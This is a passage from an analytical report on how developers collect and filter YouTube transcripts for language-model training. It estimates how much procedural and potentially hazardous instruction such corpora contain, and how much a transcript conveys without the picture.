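The filters removed 131,588 transcripts, totaling about 2.9 gigabytes. The removed transcripts averaged 22 kilobytes each, compared with less than 19 for those that were kept, so the minimum length can't explain much of the lost text. The more likely causes are videos in other languages, duplicates and toxicity, but Kandpal and colleagues don't separate these either.

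### Choosing channels instead of filtering documents

The developers had already made one large selection, of YouTube channels, before there was any text to filter. According to nkandpa2's *youtube-commons*, the code repository for this part of the Common Pile, they searched YouTube for terms such as "lecture", "symposium" and "vlog", limited the results to videos with a Creative Commons license, and scrolled through them to find channels. Then they checked the channels by hand and dropped those that posted other people's work. Common Pile's data card for the transcripts, *Creative Commons YouTube*, lists lectures, tutorials, reviews, video essays, speeches and vlogs among the content.

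A developer might select trusted channels instead of filtering each document. This has an advantage for speech, because the choice doesn't depend on the transcript and so isn't affected by transcription errors. It is also practical at a large scale. The Common Pile's channels average about 235 hours of video each. At that rate, the million hours that OpenAI reportedly transcribed would come to about 4,300 channels, which a small team could look through.

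Reviewing a channel reveals little about any particular video. Channels contributed more than 500 videos each on average, so it is unlikely that anyone watched them all. A reviewer would probably notice a channel devoted to something dangerous, but could easily miss one hazardous video among hundreds of harmless ones.

Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether the uploader owned the material, but ownership doesn't indicate whether a video is hazardous. Their search terms may even have worked against safety, since "lecture" and "symposium" tend to find experts, who are more likely than vloggers to explain an advanced technical subject correctly. A university's channel is trustworthy in the sense that its videos are accurate and honestly labeled, but accuracy makes hazardous information more dangerous.

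The choice of channels affects how much everyday instruction a corpus holds. Kandpal and colleagues write that tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented in the Common Pile as a whole. They suggest this may be one reason their models scored poorly on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Searching for "recipe" and "how to" would have produced a very different set of a million transcripts.

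Hand-picking channels makes most sense as a first step that removes the obvious problems with little effort, followed by a hazard filter on individual videos. The Common Pile hand-picked channels but did not apply a hazard filter afterwards.

### The Pile and YouTube-Commons

The Pile's YouTube Subtitles set, from 2020, consists of captions written by people, not YouTube's automatic ones. Its creator found videos through search terms and did not vet channels. Proof News found profanity and slurs in the set, some of which the Common Pile's toxicity classifiers would probably have caught. EleutherAI contributed to both corpora, and its cleaning of transcripts became more thorough over five years, but it did not cover hazardous subjects.

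The largest open collection of transcripts is YouTube-Commons, from the French company PleIAs. Oumi (2025) describes it as 22.7 million transcripts from 721,136 channels, with nearly 45 billion words. Most are machine translations, because PleIAs supplied nearly every video's text in seven languages. There are too many channels to check by hand, and Kandpal and colleagues declined to use the collection because they could not be confident that the uploaders owned the videos.

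PleIAs included transcripts from YouTube-Commons in Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports transcripts of 2,063,066 videos. The part of the corpus that holds them, which also includes Wikipedia, has only 33 billion words, so PleIAs must have left out a good part of YouTube-Commons. They may have dropped many of the translations, but the paper doesn't explain what they removed.

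Langlais and colleagues describe their cleaning at length, but nearly all of it concerns scanned documents, and they describe no step designed for transcripts. They built one program to divide broken text into sections, two to detect scanning errors and another to correct them. They also built a toxicity classifier, Celadon, because old books and newspapers contain language that would now be offensive. They skipped a general search for duplicates because early tests found very few, which they attributed to libraries having no reason to digitize a book twice. That reasoning doesn't apply to YouTube, where people often re-upload videos.

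Langlais and colleagues used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to remove personal data. With its basic settings, it caught only 55% to 60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write numbers in so many formats. Adding more patterns raised this to 85%. Corpus developers rarely publish the recall of their filters, and this result is a good reason to do so. Phone numbers are among the easiest things to filter for. Hazardous instruction is much harder to define, so a developer who hasn't measured a hazard filter's recall has no good reason to assume it is high.

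In its 2026 data card, *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons*, PleIAs now calls YouTube's captions "frequently faulty" and supplies new transcripts from a more recent speech recognizer. The planned collection has grown to 4.4 million videos and 1.09 million hours, about as much as OpenAI reportedly transcribed, though more than half of this is an estimate for a part that PleIAs is still collecting. The card lists educational content and lectures among the subjects but describes no content filter.

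*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes how GPT-NL, a Dutch project, machine-translated the older English and Spanish transcripts from Common Corpus into Dutch. The developers standardized the text, removed duplicates, and deleted markers such as "[laughter]" and "[music]". They examined web-crawl text further and filtered it by hand before adding it, but they only cleaned up the form of the transcripts, even though these had been through two error-prone steps, speech recognition and translation. If YouTube's recognizer wrote "need" for "knead", the translator would have produced the Dutch word for "need", which does not sound like the Dutch word for "knead". A filter designed to recognize likely mishearings could then no longer use the similarity in sound to detect the error.

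### Lessons turned into a textbook

*2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a much more thoroughly filtered corpus. To train models that handle both pictures and text, researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba turned instructional videos into a "multimodal textbook", with frames from each video placed between passages of its narration.

The researchers used a language model to list 3,915 topics in mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science, engineering and computer science, and took the top 50 YouTube results for each. They then removed duplicates and used a language model to check each video's title, description and comments and exclude anything irrelevant, pornographic or illegal. This left 159,565 videos. The searches could have returned at most 195,750, so the two steps together removed no more than about 36,000.

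Whisper large-v3 then transcribed the videos. Simple rules removed those that were not in English, were under ten seconds long or contained very little speech. After that a language model read each remaining transcript and judged three things:

- whether it was about the topic of the search, rather than, say, an advertisement
- whether it contained enough knowledge, as opposed to filler such as "the next up is this"
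- whether Whisper had transcribed it properly, without repetition or obvious errors

This stage removed 53% of the videos, leaving 75,000, while the Common Pile's filters removed 12% of transcripts. The two figures measure different things, because the first team wanted only good lessons and the Common Pile team wanted most of the speech it could legally use, but they show how much the aim of a corpus affects what its developers remove.

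The exclusion of illegal content is the closest any of these corpora comes to a hazard filter. It relied on descriptions and comments rather than the transcript, so transcription errors could not affect it, but it also could not detect hazards in what the speaker said, and a video with an innocent title would have passed. The later check for relevance probably gave more protection, because a transcript had to match a topic from an ordinary school subject, and hazardous instruction would seldom match one closely. A list of approved subjects can exclude dangers that no one thought to name, but it would be useless for a general corpus because it also excludes nearly everything else.

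The pipeline already used a language model to check every transcript against three criteria, so the researchers could have added a fourth, about hazards, for little extra money. Developers of larger corpora might find it too expensive to run a large model on every document, but they could run a small classifier first and send only the doubtful cases to the large model.

Finally, another model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rewrote the transcripts to make them more fluent without changing their meaning, because the raw transcripts had higher perplexity than standard text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a passage, and informal speech is harder to predict for a model trained mostly on writing. Rewriting could help a hazard filter that runs afterwards, because the text is closer to the written pages on which developers usually train such filters and because the model may repair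 some errors. It would very likely change "need the dough" back to "knead the dough". It couldn't correct "two minutes" to "ten minutes" unless the baker mentioned the time elsewhere, and readers would have no reason to suspect a mistake in the fluent new sentence.

### Cleaning for speech recognizers

Developers of speech recognizers also filter transcripts heavily, though for a different purpose. They need audio paired with exactly what the speaker said, because a recognizer trained on bad pairs learns to make mistakes. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) lists typical faults: misspellings, missing or added words where the timing is off, and text that no one spoke.

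The usual check, which Ngo and colleagues used, discards a caption if it differs too much from a speech recognizer's transcript of the same audio. For example, it would discard a caption that reads "subscribe for more recipes" while a baker is explaining how to knead. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Distil-Whisper, a smaller version of Whisper, was also trained on transcripts selected by word error rate, a measure of how much two transcripts differ.

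That paper also describes Granary, a corpus in 25 languages from the chipmaker Nvidia. Its developers cut the audio into segments, transcribed them in two passes with a speech recognizer, filtered out text that matched no speech in the audio, and restored the punctuation. Nvidia trained two recognizers on the result, including Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3, one of the fastest and cheapest systems of 2026.

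None of these checks concerns the subject of the speech. When developers write that they "filtered" a speech corpus, they usually mean only that they checked that the words match the audio. This cleaning could still help a hazard filter indirectly by making its input text more accurate.

It isn't clear how much filtering speech recognizers need. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* points out that Whisper performs well even though OpenAI kept most of the data it collected, and that researchers have hardly tested the effect of filtering on very large datasets. One project removed every sample in which more than half of the characters were wrong, but never checked whether this helped. Another project tested the effect of filtering, but on only 160 hours of speech.

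The same methods also work when the transcripts are meant for a language model. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes training small text models on transcripts from two collections of video filmed from the wearer's point of view and one of instructional videos. The researchers used WhisperX, an extension of Whisper that gives each word a confidence score, and dropped passages with low scores because the recognizer had probably invented them. The instructional videos scored significantly higher than the others, perhaps because people speak more clearly when they are teaching. Applying one confidence threshold to a mixed collection would therefore tend to remove more casual speech than instruction. A filter intended only to remove bad transcription would raise the share of step-by-step instruction in the corpus, including harmful instruction.

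Such checks need the audio, or at least scores saved during transcription. The Common Pile's software stores plain text, and nkandpa2 suggests deleting each audio file as soon as it is transcribed, because audio takes up much more space. Checking those transcripts later would require downloading the videos again, and some will no longer be on YouTube. PleIAs distributes the audio with its new transcripts, which makes them far easier to check.

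### What open corpora reveal about closed ones

The open corpora give a reasonable idea of ordinary practice, because companies that keep their corpora secret have access to the same tools and many of their engineers read the same papers. Developers usually check transcripts for language, length and duplicates, and sometimes for toxicity, but they don't usually check them for hazardous subjects.

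Any one company's filtering may still differ from ordinary practice. The open projects described here mainly aimed to show that developers can train models on legally safe text, or to teach models school subjects. OpenAI, by contrast, has described hazard filters for some of its models. Companies may also have started with more hazardous material if they collected videos without regard to license or channel.

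When they announced the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues complained that no organization warning about its models' knowledge of weapons had disclosed anything about how it filtered its data. This was slightly too strong, because OpenAI had mentioned such filtering in its GPT-4o system card the year before, but they were right that no one outside the companies could check the filtering. They added that best practices for removing this kind of material did not yet exist, and they applied no hazard filter to any source in their own corpus.

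Text from an open corpus can also end up in a closed one. An earlier version of the *Common Corpus* paper (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza et al., 2025) names Anthropic as a user of the corpus but doesn't specify what Anthropic used it for or whether that included the transcripts. Even if it did, the documentation would describe only the text as PleIAs released it, and Anthropic could have filtered it again.

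Documentation has gaps even when developers mean to publish everything. The Common Pile's software can run Whisper models of several sizes, which differ in accuracy, but Kandpal and colleagues don't specify which one they used. The data card for their web pages mentions a second check of licenses that led to "todo domains being removed", where "todo" is evidently a placeholder for a number that was never filled in. PleIAs's card gives the English share of YouTube-Commons as 40% in one place and 67% in another.

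The raw and filtered transcripts of the Common Pile are both public, so researchers could run a hazard classifier over the two versions and have experts read a random sample of what it flagged and what it passed. They could then estimate how much hazardous instruction the raw transcripts contained and how much of it the existing filters happened to remove. For a closed corpus, only the developer or an auditor with access to the data can run that test.

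## Counts and estimates of procedural content

Kandpal and colleagues published the size of their transcripts and their filter settings, so readers can calculate how much text an hour of video yields. The share of that text that is instruction is harder to estimate, because sources define instruction differently and uploaders label their videos carelessly. On the assumptions set out below, a million hours of ordinary YouTube video would contain between about 140 million and 3.5 billion tokens of procedural content. The higher figure is 0.035% of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

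### Tokens in an hour of speech

Before filtering, the Common Pile's transcripts came to 21.5 gigabytes of text from 470,000 hours of video. English text averages roughly four bytes per token, which gives:

21.5 billion bytes ÷ 470,000 hours ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 11,400 tokens per hour

Speaking rates give nearly the same estimate. Someone who talks at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour, or about 12,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. The Common Pile's figure is probably a little lower because its videos include pauses and music.

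Kandpal and colleagues seem to have used the same conversion. Their token figure for each source is its size divided by four, even for computer code, which a tokenizer would split differently from prose. Narration consists mostly of short, common words, so a direct count might differ from 11,400 by 10% or 20%. That difference would matter little here, because the uncertainty about what counts as instruction is far larger.

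The choice of videos matters more. Kandpal and colleagues looked for channels with a lot of speech, and their videos average 25 minutes, much longer than most on YouTube. A video in which a woodworker planes a board in silence half the time yields half as many tokens per hour as one with continuous speech. The estimate of 11,400 is therefore reasonable for lectures and heavily narrated tutorials but too high for a random mixture of videos.

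At this rate, the million hours that OpenAI reportedly transcribed would yield 11.4 billion tokens. Their share of a corpus depends on its size:

| Size of corpus | Share from a million hours of speech |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.1% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.11% |
| 30 trillion tokens | 0.04% |

Recent models are near the bottom of this table. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, a model from 2025, on 36 trillion.

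The Common Pile's 4.7 billion tokens of filtered transcripts made up a larger share, 0.47%, because the training run was only about one trillion tokens. Many of the other sources were repeated six times, and doing the same with the transcripts would have raised their share to about 2.7%.

### The Atlantic's count of how-to videos

In September 2025, Atlantic reporter Alex Reisner published a count of YouTube videos in data sets that AI developers distribute. The total was more than 15.8 million videos from over 2 million channels, in at least 13 data sets, according to an extract in Briefly's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies*. "Nearly 1 million of them, by my count, are how-to videos," Reisner wrote, which is about 6% of the total.

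Such data sets typically leave out identifying details, so Reisner extracted each video's unique identifier and looked it up on YouTube, according to Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos*. This method reliably identifies the videos that are still online, but it doesn't show which of them are how-to videos. If Reisner relied on YouTube's "Howto & Style" category, the count would include people showing off new clothes and miss a chemistry tutorial that its creator had filed under "Education". Counting by title would produce different errors.

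In an editor's note reproduced in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025), The Atlantic also cautioned that a video's presence in a data set doesn't prove that a company trained on it. Companies could have left out some of the videos when they built their products.

A further difficulty for transcripts is that developers mostly used these data sets to build systems that work with pictures. Nieman Lab (2025) found that Meta and ByteDance used one of them, Microsoft's HD-VILA-100M, for video generators, and that Snap used it for research on video captioning, search and generation. Runway's data set for its Gen-3 video generator included 382 videos from The New York Times's cooking channel, and hundreds of the channel's videos were tagged "scrambling eggs" in a leaked Runway spreadsheet. Companies that want text may prefer interviews and lectures,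 in which people talk almost continuously, to the demonstrations that companies will seek out for footage of hands at work.

The 6% figure is still useful because it comes from collections that AI developers assembled, but it is only a rough guide to the share of instruction in a collection of transcripts.

The makers of public speech corpora selected for talk, though not necessarily for instruction. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited 95 public speech data sets totaling 775,000 hours. Internet video, chiefly YouTube, supplied far more hours than any other source, none of which reached 100,000. Together, the data sets would make about 9 billion tokens of text, or less if they overlap. The audit can't show how much of this is instructional, because it classified the speech by source, language and license terms,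 which don't distinguish tutorials from talk shows.

### A collection made only of instruction

To build HowTo100M, a research data set from 2019, its creators searched YouTube for each of more than 23,000 physical tasks taken from the website WikiHow. They collected 1.2 million narrated videos, about 134,000 hours in all. At 11,400 tokens an hour, that would be about 1.5 billion tokens.

This is probably an overestimate, because people often stop talking while they demonstrate something. We also can't use the collection's size to estimate what share of all YouTube videos is instructional, because its creators looked specifically for instruction rather than sampling YouTube as a whole.

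HowTo100M contains more instructional videos than Reisner counted in at least 13 data sets. Either most of its videos were not in the data sets Reisner examined, or Reisner used a narrower definition of "how-to".

### Random samples of YouTube

YouTube doesn't publish a breakdown of what it hosts, and its search results favor popular videos. To get a fair sample, researchers have had to exploit the way YouTube names its videos. Each video has an 11-character identifier. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, tried identifiers at random, much as a pollster dials random telephone numbers. The share of attempts that find a video also gives an estimate of how many videos exist:

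total videos ≈ possible identifiers × (videos found ÷ identifiers tried)

This is slow because nearly every identifier is unused. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that the researchers later switched to. YouTube's search engine treats a hyphen in an identifier as a break between words, so a search for a short string of characters can return several videos whose identifiers begin with that string followed by a hyphen. The two methods produced similar samples.

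McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) used the faster method to collect 246,381 videos between September 2023 and March 2024 for *One Platform, Four Languages*. The median length was 119 seconds in English and 29 seconds in Hindi, and half of the English videos had 38 views or fewer.

These samples are the best available picture of YouTube as a whole, but they give a poor estimate of how much of it is instruction. Uploaders can choose a category for each video, but most don't. The default, "People & Blogs", covered 45% of the English videos and 68% of the Hindi ones. Uploaders had filed 8% of the remaining English videos and 22% of the remaining Hindi ones under "Education", so the share of instruction may vary a good deal by language.

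Labels can be badly wrong even for an easily recognized subject. Uploaders had labeled slightly under 13% of videos in the original sample as gaming. Researchers who watched a subset judged nearly 30% to be about video games, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). The labels had missed more than half of the gaming videos. They could easily miss as much instruction, since a person who films a quick repair for a relative has no reason to pick a category.

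Zheng and colleagues also write of their own data that metadata cannot adequately describe what videos contain. Someone has to watch the videos or read the transcripts. Samples are also becoming harder to get because YouTube now blocks automated requests more aggressively, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to AI companies scraping the site.

A smaller data set offers more detail. *Aggregate data, by uploader-chosen category*, a table on a blog about copyright, breaks down 10,062 videos by category and length. These are some of its figures:

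| Category | Share of videos | Share of hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howto & Style | 3.4% | 2.5% | 7.7 minutes |
| Education | 5.8% | 9.0% | 16.3 minutes |
| Science & Technology | 3.4% | 2.9% | 9.0 minutes |
| Autos & Vehicles | 2.4% | 1.1% | 4.9 minutes |
| Gaming | 11.2% | 22.1% | 20.9 minutes |
| Music | 15.4% | 10.2% | 7.0 minutes |
| People & Blogs (default) | 21.9% | 16.9% | 8.2 minutes |

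For training text, the share of hours matters more than the share of videos. How-to videos make up a smaller share of hours than of videos because they are shorter than average, and the opposite is true of lessons filed under "Education", which are longer.

This is not a true random sample of YouTube because it contains too many popular videos. Its median video had 489 views, more than ten times the figure McGrady and colleagues found. That may make it a better model of a training corpus than a random sample would be, because developers who find videos through search also get popular ones. McGrady and colleagues found that "Howto & Style" was consistently among the categories with the highest median views, so a developer who searches YouTube will probably collect more instructional video than a random sample would contain.

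### A low and a high estimate

Transcribing a million hours of general YouTube video would produce 11.4 billion tokens. The number of procedural tokens among them depends largely on the definition of "procedural".

For a low estimate, count only videos that their uploaders filed under "Howto & Style", which make up 2.5% of hours in the blog's table. Then count only the narration that describes a step. A baker also greets viewers, thanks a sponsor and tells a story about a grandmother's oven. Half is a guess for the share that remains:

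11.4 billion × 2.5% × 50% ≈ 140 million tokens

For a high estimate, count every word of every video in "Howto & Style", "Education", "Science & Technology" and "Autos & Vehicles". Together these account for 15.5% of hours. Assume also that the developer skips music and gaming, and that videos in the default category have the same mixture of subjects as those in the remaining categories. Taking all three groups out of the total leaves 50.9% of the original hours, so the instructional share rises:

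15.5% ÷ 50.9% ≈ 30.4%

11.4 billion × 30.4% ≈ 3.5 billion tokens

The high estimate is about 25 times the low one, although both start from the same table and the same million hours. Reisner's count gives a figure between them. If the how-to videos in those data sets were shorter than average by the same proportion as in the blog's table, 6% of videos would make up roughly 4.5% of the hours.

| What counts as procedural | Share of hours | Tokens per million hours | Share of 10 trillion tokens |
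|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spoken in "Howto & Style" videos | 2.5%, half of it counted | 0.14 billion | 0.0014% |
| All narration in how-to videos, at the Atlantic's rate | About 4.5% | 0.5 billion | 0.005% |
| All narration in four instructional categories | 30% | 3.5 billion | 0.035% |

The middle figure is the most plausible for a general collection, though the true value could easily be two or three times higher or lower. The high estimate includes history lectures and car reviews, which seldom give instructions. The low estimate leaves out every tutorial whose uploader kept the default category.

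The estimate depends heavily on whether gaming videos count as procedural content. A video that explains how to beat a level, button by button, literally fits the definition. If the high estimate included all gaming videos, the share would rise from 30% to 51% and the total to 5.9 billion tokens. Most people concerned about what language models learn from instructions would not want to count gaming videos, and many of the videos have no commentary. But a classifier trained to recognize sequences of steps would flag the ones that do explain a level, which would look like a surge in instructional content.

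A developer who searches for instructional videos can exceed all of these estimates. If all of the million hours came from searches like those used to build HowTo100M, nearly all 11.4 billion tokens would be instructional narration.

All of these figures count text that is about carrying out a task, whether or not a reader could follow it without the picture.

### Comparison with written instruction

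Language models also learn procedures from written text, which is far more plentiful than transcribed speech. The Common Pile allows a direct comparison of the two because Kandpal and colleagues list how many tokens each source contributed to training.

| Source | Tokens in the training mixture | Kind of instruction it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube transcripts | 4.7 billion | Tutorials and lectures, among much else |
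| Foodista | 0.12 billion | Recipes |
| StackExchange | 134.6 billion | Answers to practical and technical questions |
| peS2o (research papers) | 273.9 billion | Descriptions of experimental methods |

Spoken instruction could easily contribute more training text than a small website. If recipes made up just 2.6% of the transcripts' text, they would equal Foodista's whole contribution, even though the developers used Foodista six times.

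Larger sources may contain more procedural text than the transcripts do. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 29 times as many tokens as the transcripts. If one twentieth of that text gives step-by-step instructions, those instructions amount to 6.7 billion tokens, more than all the transcripts combined. Research papers supplied even more text. If a tenth of it describes methods, they contributed about 27 billion tokens of technical procedures, much of it more exact than spoken instructions.

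These fractions are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. The same is true of a general web corpus. If 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus were how-to pages, it would hold 100 billion tokens of written instruction, which is 200 times the middle estimate for a million hours of video and nearly 30 times the high one. Written how-to text would have to be under 0.035% of the corpus to fall below the high estimate, which is hard to believe given how many recipes, software guides and repair forums are on the web. Measuring the real share would require a classifier for instructional pages, and its designer would have to decide what counts as instructional, just as anyone counting videos would.

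Volume matters, but a transcript adds most when it describes something that written sources leave out. For example, a thousand web pages may repeat one bread recipe, while a single video contains a trick that its baker never wrote down. None of these counts measures how often transcripts add such details.

### How much speech there is to transcribe

The research firm Omdia estimated that YouTube had 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, with a total length of 280,000 years, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). That is about 2.45 billion hours, so the million hours that OpenAI reportedly transcribed would be 0.04% of the total.

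The random samples support a total of this order. McGrady and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly 15 billion public videos in June 2024, and the average video length in their samples ranged from 196 seconds in Hindi to 635 seconds in English. At those averages, 15 billion videos would total between 0.8 and 2.6 billion hours. YouTube has grown quickly since then.

If every hour contained as much speech as the Common Pile's videos, the whole of YouTube would yield:

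2.45 billion hours × 11,400 tokens per hour ≈ 28 trillion tokens

This estimate is about the size of the largest disclosed training corpora, but it is an upper bound that no project could approach. TechSpot reported that about 40% of videos are music with no voice-over. Many others are family clips, silent footage or a few seconds of a ceremony.

Much of the speech is also in languages other than English. McGrady and colleagues used Whisper to detect each video's language and kept only results above a confidence threshold. Of their 246,381 videos, 33,772 (14%) were identified as English this way. Applying that share to the upper bound gives about 4 trillion tokens of reasonably clear English. The true figure could be twice as high because English videos run longer than average. It could also be lower because the language detection did not separate speech from singing.

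If 2.5% of those 4 trillion tokens came from how-to videos, YouTube would hold around 100 billion tokens of instructional narration in English, 200 times the middle estimate for a million hours. Developers are therefore far from running out of spoken instruction. They are limited instead by access to the audio, the law, and whether they think the text is worth having.

Some of this speech may add little new information to a model's training data. Omdia attributes part of YouTube's recent growth to AI-generated content. When a synthetic voice reads a script that a language model wrote, transcribing the video only recovers the model's text, possibly with new errors.

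### Why a how-to count is not a hazard count

Nearly all how-to videos are harmless, so an estimate of 0.5 billion procedural tokens is almost useless for working out how many hazardous ones a corpus contains. Reisner counted how-to videos, the blog's table records what uploaders chose, and McGrady and colleagues studied language, length and popularity, but none of them measured hazardous instruction.

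The amount of dangerous content in a training set does not necessarily rise with the amount of procedural content. A developer who adds a million bread tutorials greatly increases the procedural content and adds nothing dangerous. The how-to category may not be the best place to look for dangerous content, because uploaders would probably file an expert's lecture under "Education" or leave it in the default category.

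YouTube's metadata is not a good substitute. Zheng and colleagues publish the share of videos with age restrictions, but YouTube also restricts videos for sex, violence and bad language, and a dry technical talk might not be restricted.

A random sample could in principle directly measure the share of videos that are hazardous, but such videos are probably so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. If a random sample of n items contains no example of something, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If experts watched 1,000 random videos and found nothing hazardous, they could conclude only that fewer than about 0.3% of videos are hazardous, which would allow for up to 87 million among Omdia's 29 billion.

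Even if experts watched all 246,381 videos in McGrady and colleagues' sample and found no hazardous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 in 100,000, or roughly 350,000 videos across YouTube. A classifier could reduce the number of videos experts need to check, but transcription errors or informal speech could make it miss more hazardous ones. The study would then underestimate the hazard in transcripts unless experts also read a sample of the transcripts the classifier didn't flag.

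## What narration teaches without the picture

Much of the narration classed as procedural may be hard to follow without the picture. Studies of instructional videos suggest that transcripts keep most of the main actions but often lose what the speaker is holding, pointing at or doing in silence. But some of the most useful speech describes things the camera never shows. Training experiments offer much weaker evidence about what a language model gains from either kind of speech.

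### How often speakers describe what they are showing

Researchers who train vision models on instructional video want each sentence to match the picture, so several groups have checked by hand how often it does. *HowTo100M* (2019), which introduced the video collection of the same name, reports one such check. *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (Han, Xie and Zisserman, 2022) and *DenseStep2M* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) report later checks of other samples from the collection.

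| Study | Sample | Speech that matches something in the video | Speech that matches the picture at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HowTo100M* | 400 short clips | Not measured | 51%, by a loose standard |
| Han and colleagues | 80 videos, 10 hours | 30% of sentences | 15% of sentences |
| Ge and colleagues | 10 videos, 408 sentences | 21.3% of sentences | 15.2% of sentences |

The 51% is higher because a clip passed if it showed at least one object or action that the speaker mentioned. A clip of a baker talking about a grandmother's oven while standing next to an oven would pass. Han and colleagues put their total at 49,000 sentences, but at their average of 61 per video, the total would be about 4,900.

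Narration can be useful to a reader even when it matches nothing on screen. A vision model can learn nothing from "let it rest for an hour", because there is nothing to see, but a reader needs that sentence. Han and colleagues' examples of unmatched sentences include remarks about taste and explanations of what an action will do. *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023) also lists greetings, praise for a favorite tool, waiting times, and alternatives that the speaker doesn't demonstrate, such as shredding cheese in a food processor instead of by hand. A language model would gain nothing from the greetings but might gain a good deal from the alternatives and waiting times.

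In Han and colleagues' sample, about half of the sentences that matched an action came before or after it. This mismatch in timing is a serious problem for a vision model but usually a minor one for a reader. However, Han and colleagues also found that speakers often describe steps in a different order from how they perform them. Someone might spread glue on a joint and only then mention that the wood has to be dry, and a reader following the transcript line by line would learn this too late.

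Speakers also skip demonstrations that seem unnecessary. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) gives the example "select the correct program", which the video doesn't demonstrate because the words seem clear enough. Someone who doesn't already know which program is correct can't learn it from those words.

### How much of a step the speaker puts into words

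Xu, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Structured Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Cooking Videos*, had annotators watch 356 cooking videos and mark the spoken sentences that went with a necessary step. The annotators marked 3,569 of 15,523 sentences, or 23%. The rest included introductions, chat and comments that were not part of the procedure.

This suggests that the low estimate of procedural content, which assumed that half of the narration in how-to videos describes steps, was too high. If the share is 23%, a million hours of general YouTube video would yield about 65 million tokens of spoken steps, not 140 million. But the annotators skipped repeated steps and recorded only actions they could both see and hear about, so a lot of useful advice didn't count.

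Videos found by searching for instruction aren't all instructional, either. HowTo100M reports that of 100 sampled videos, 71 were instructional, 12 were vlogs and 7 were product reviews or advertisements. If the different kinds of video contain similar amounts of speech, only about 8 billion of the 11.4 billion tokens in a million hours collected the same way would come from instructional videos.

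For each step, Xu and colleagues' annotators wrote down the action and its details, such as the object, tool or place, and compared these with what the cook had said.

| | Stated in the transcript | Replaced by a pronoun | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (4,004) | 69.8% | Not applicable | 30.2% |
| Details (6,070) | 75.0% | 14.4% | 10.6% |

A missing verb usually does little harm. When a cook says "just a pinch of salt in", any reader understands that the salt goes into the food. Pronouns can cause more trouble. "Put it in the pan" is clear if the previous sentence mentioned the fish, but *Unsupervised Visual-Linguistic Reference Resolution in Instructional Videos* (2017) points out that the "it" in "Cut it" could be almost any ingredient. Details the cook never mentions are the hardest to recover. One cook says "put the mixture inside", meaning inside the oven. An experienced baker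 would guess this, but a beginner might not.

Xu and colleagues don't count missing quantities and settings separately. Some cooks are precise, such as one who says to rotate a pizza every thirty to forty-five seconds, while others say "a pinch" or pour without giving an amount. The table also understates how much is missing, because the annotators didn't record anything that a cook did without mentioning it.

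### Extracting the steps by machine

If software can recover a procedure from the transcript alone, the text must contain much of it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues' best text-only classifier found 78% of the sentences that described a step, but about half of the sentences it flagged did not describe one. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 60.2 out of 100. Adding the video raised the score only to 60.8, and a classifier that used the video alone scored 41.3. The words therefore supplied most of the information the software could use, though the vision models of the time were weak.

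The software did much worse at extracting the content of each step. Even when the researchers specified which sentences to use, its best exact-match F1 scores were 44.3 for verbs and 2.2 for details. Exact matching counts even a slightly different phrase as wrong, but some failures were real mistakes. Speech recognition errors, such as "add flower" for "add flour", produced wrong ingredients.

Newer language models can turn a transcript into an orderly list of steps. *Do Recipes Have Personas?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to extract steps from transcripts of popular recipe videos. Long videos averaged 14.8 steps and 1,800 words, while short ones averaged 9.3 steps and 176 words. That is about one step per 120 words in the long videos and one per 19 in the short ones. A filter that dropped documents under a few hundred words would remove most of the short recipes and keep the long ones, which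 have far fewer steps per word.

These averages probably make transcripts in general look better than they are. The researchers discarded any transcript in which GPT-5.4 could not find at least two cooking actions and two ingredients, which would exclude silent demonstrations set to music. A model trained on many recipes may also add a step the cook never mentioned, which makes the list more useful but a less reliable measure of what the transcript contains.

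Ge and colleagues had one group of models write steps from transcripts and video frames together, and another model write steps from the transcripts alone. They then trained a small video model on each set of steps and tested both versions on 100 videos for which people had written out the steps.

| Training data for the video model | Human-written steps it found | Its own steps that were correct |
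|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 62.6% | 51.2% |
| Steps from transcripts alone | 68.2% | 49.3% |
| Steps from transcripts and frames | 73.6% | 55.3% |

Steps from transcripts alone produced about half of the improvement in finding steps, with slightly more mistakes. This is only indirect evidence of what the text contains, because the video model also had frames and transcripts. The comparison also favors the pipeline with frames, which used a second, stronger language model to correct its steps, while the text-only version apparently did not.

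### Gluing a chair joint

Without the picture, narration can lose information unevenly. Suppose a woodworker films the repair of a loose chair leg, and a speech recognizer transcribes every word correctly.

| What the woodworker says or does | What a reader of the transcript could do | What the reader could not do |
|---|---|---|
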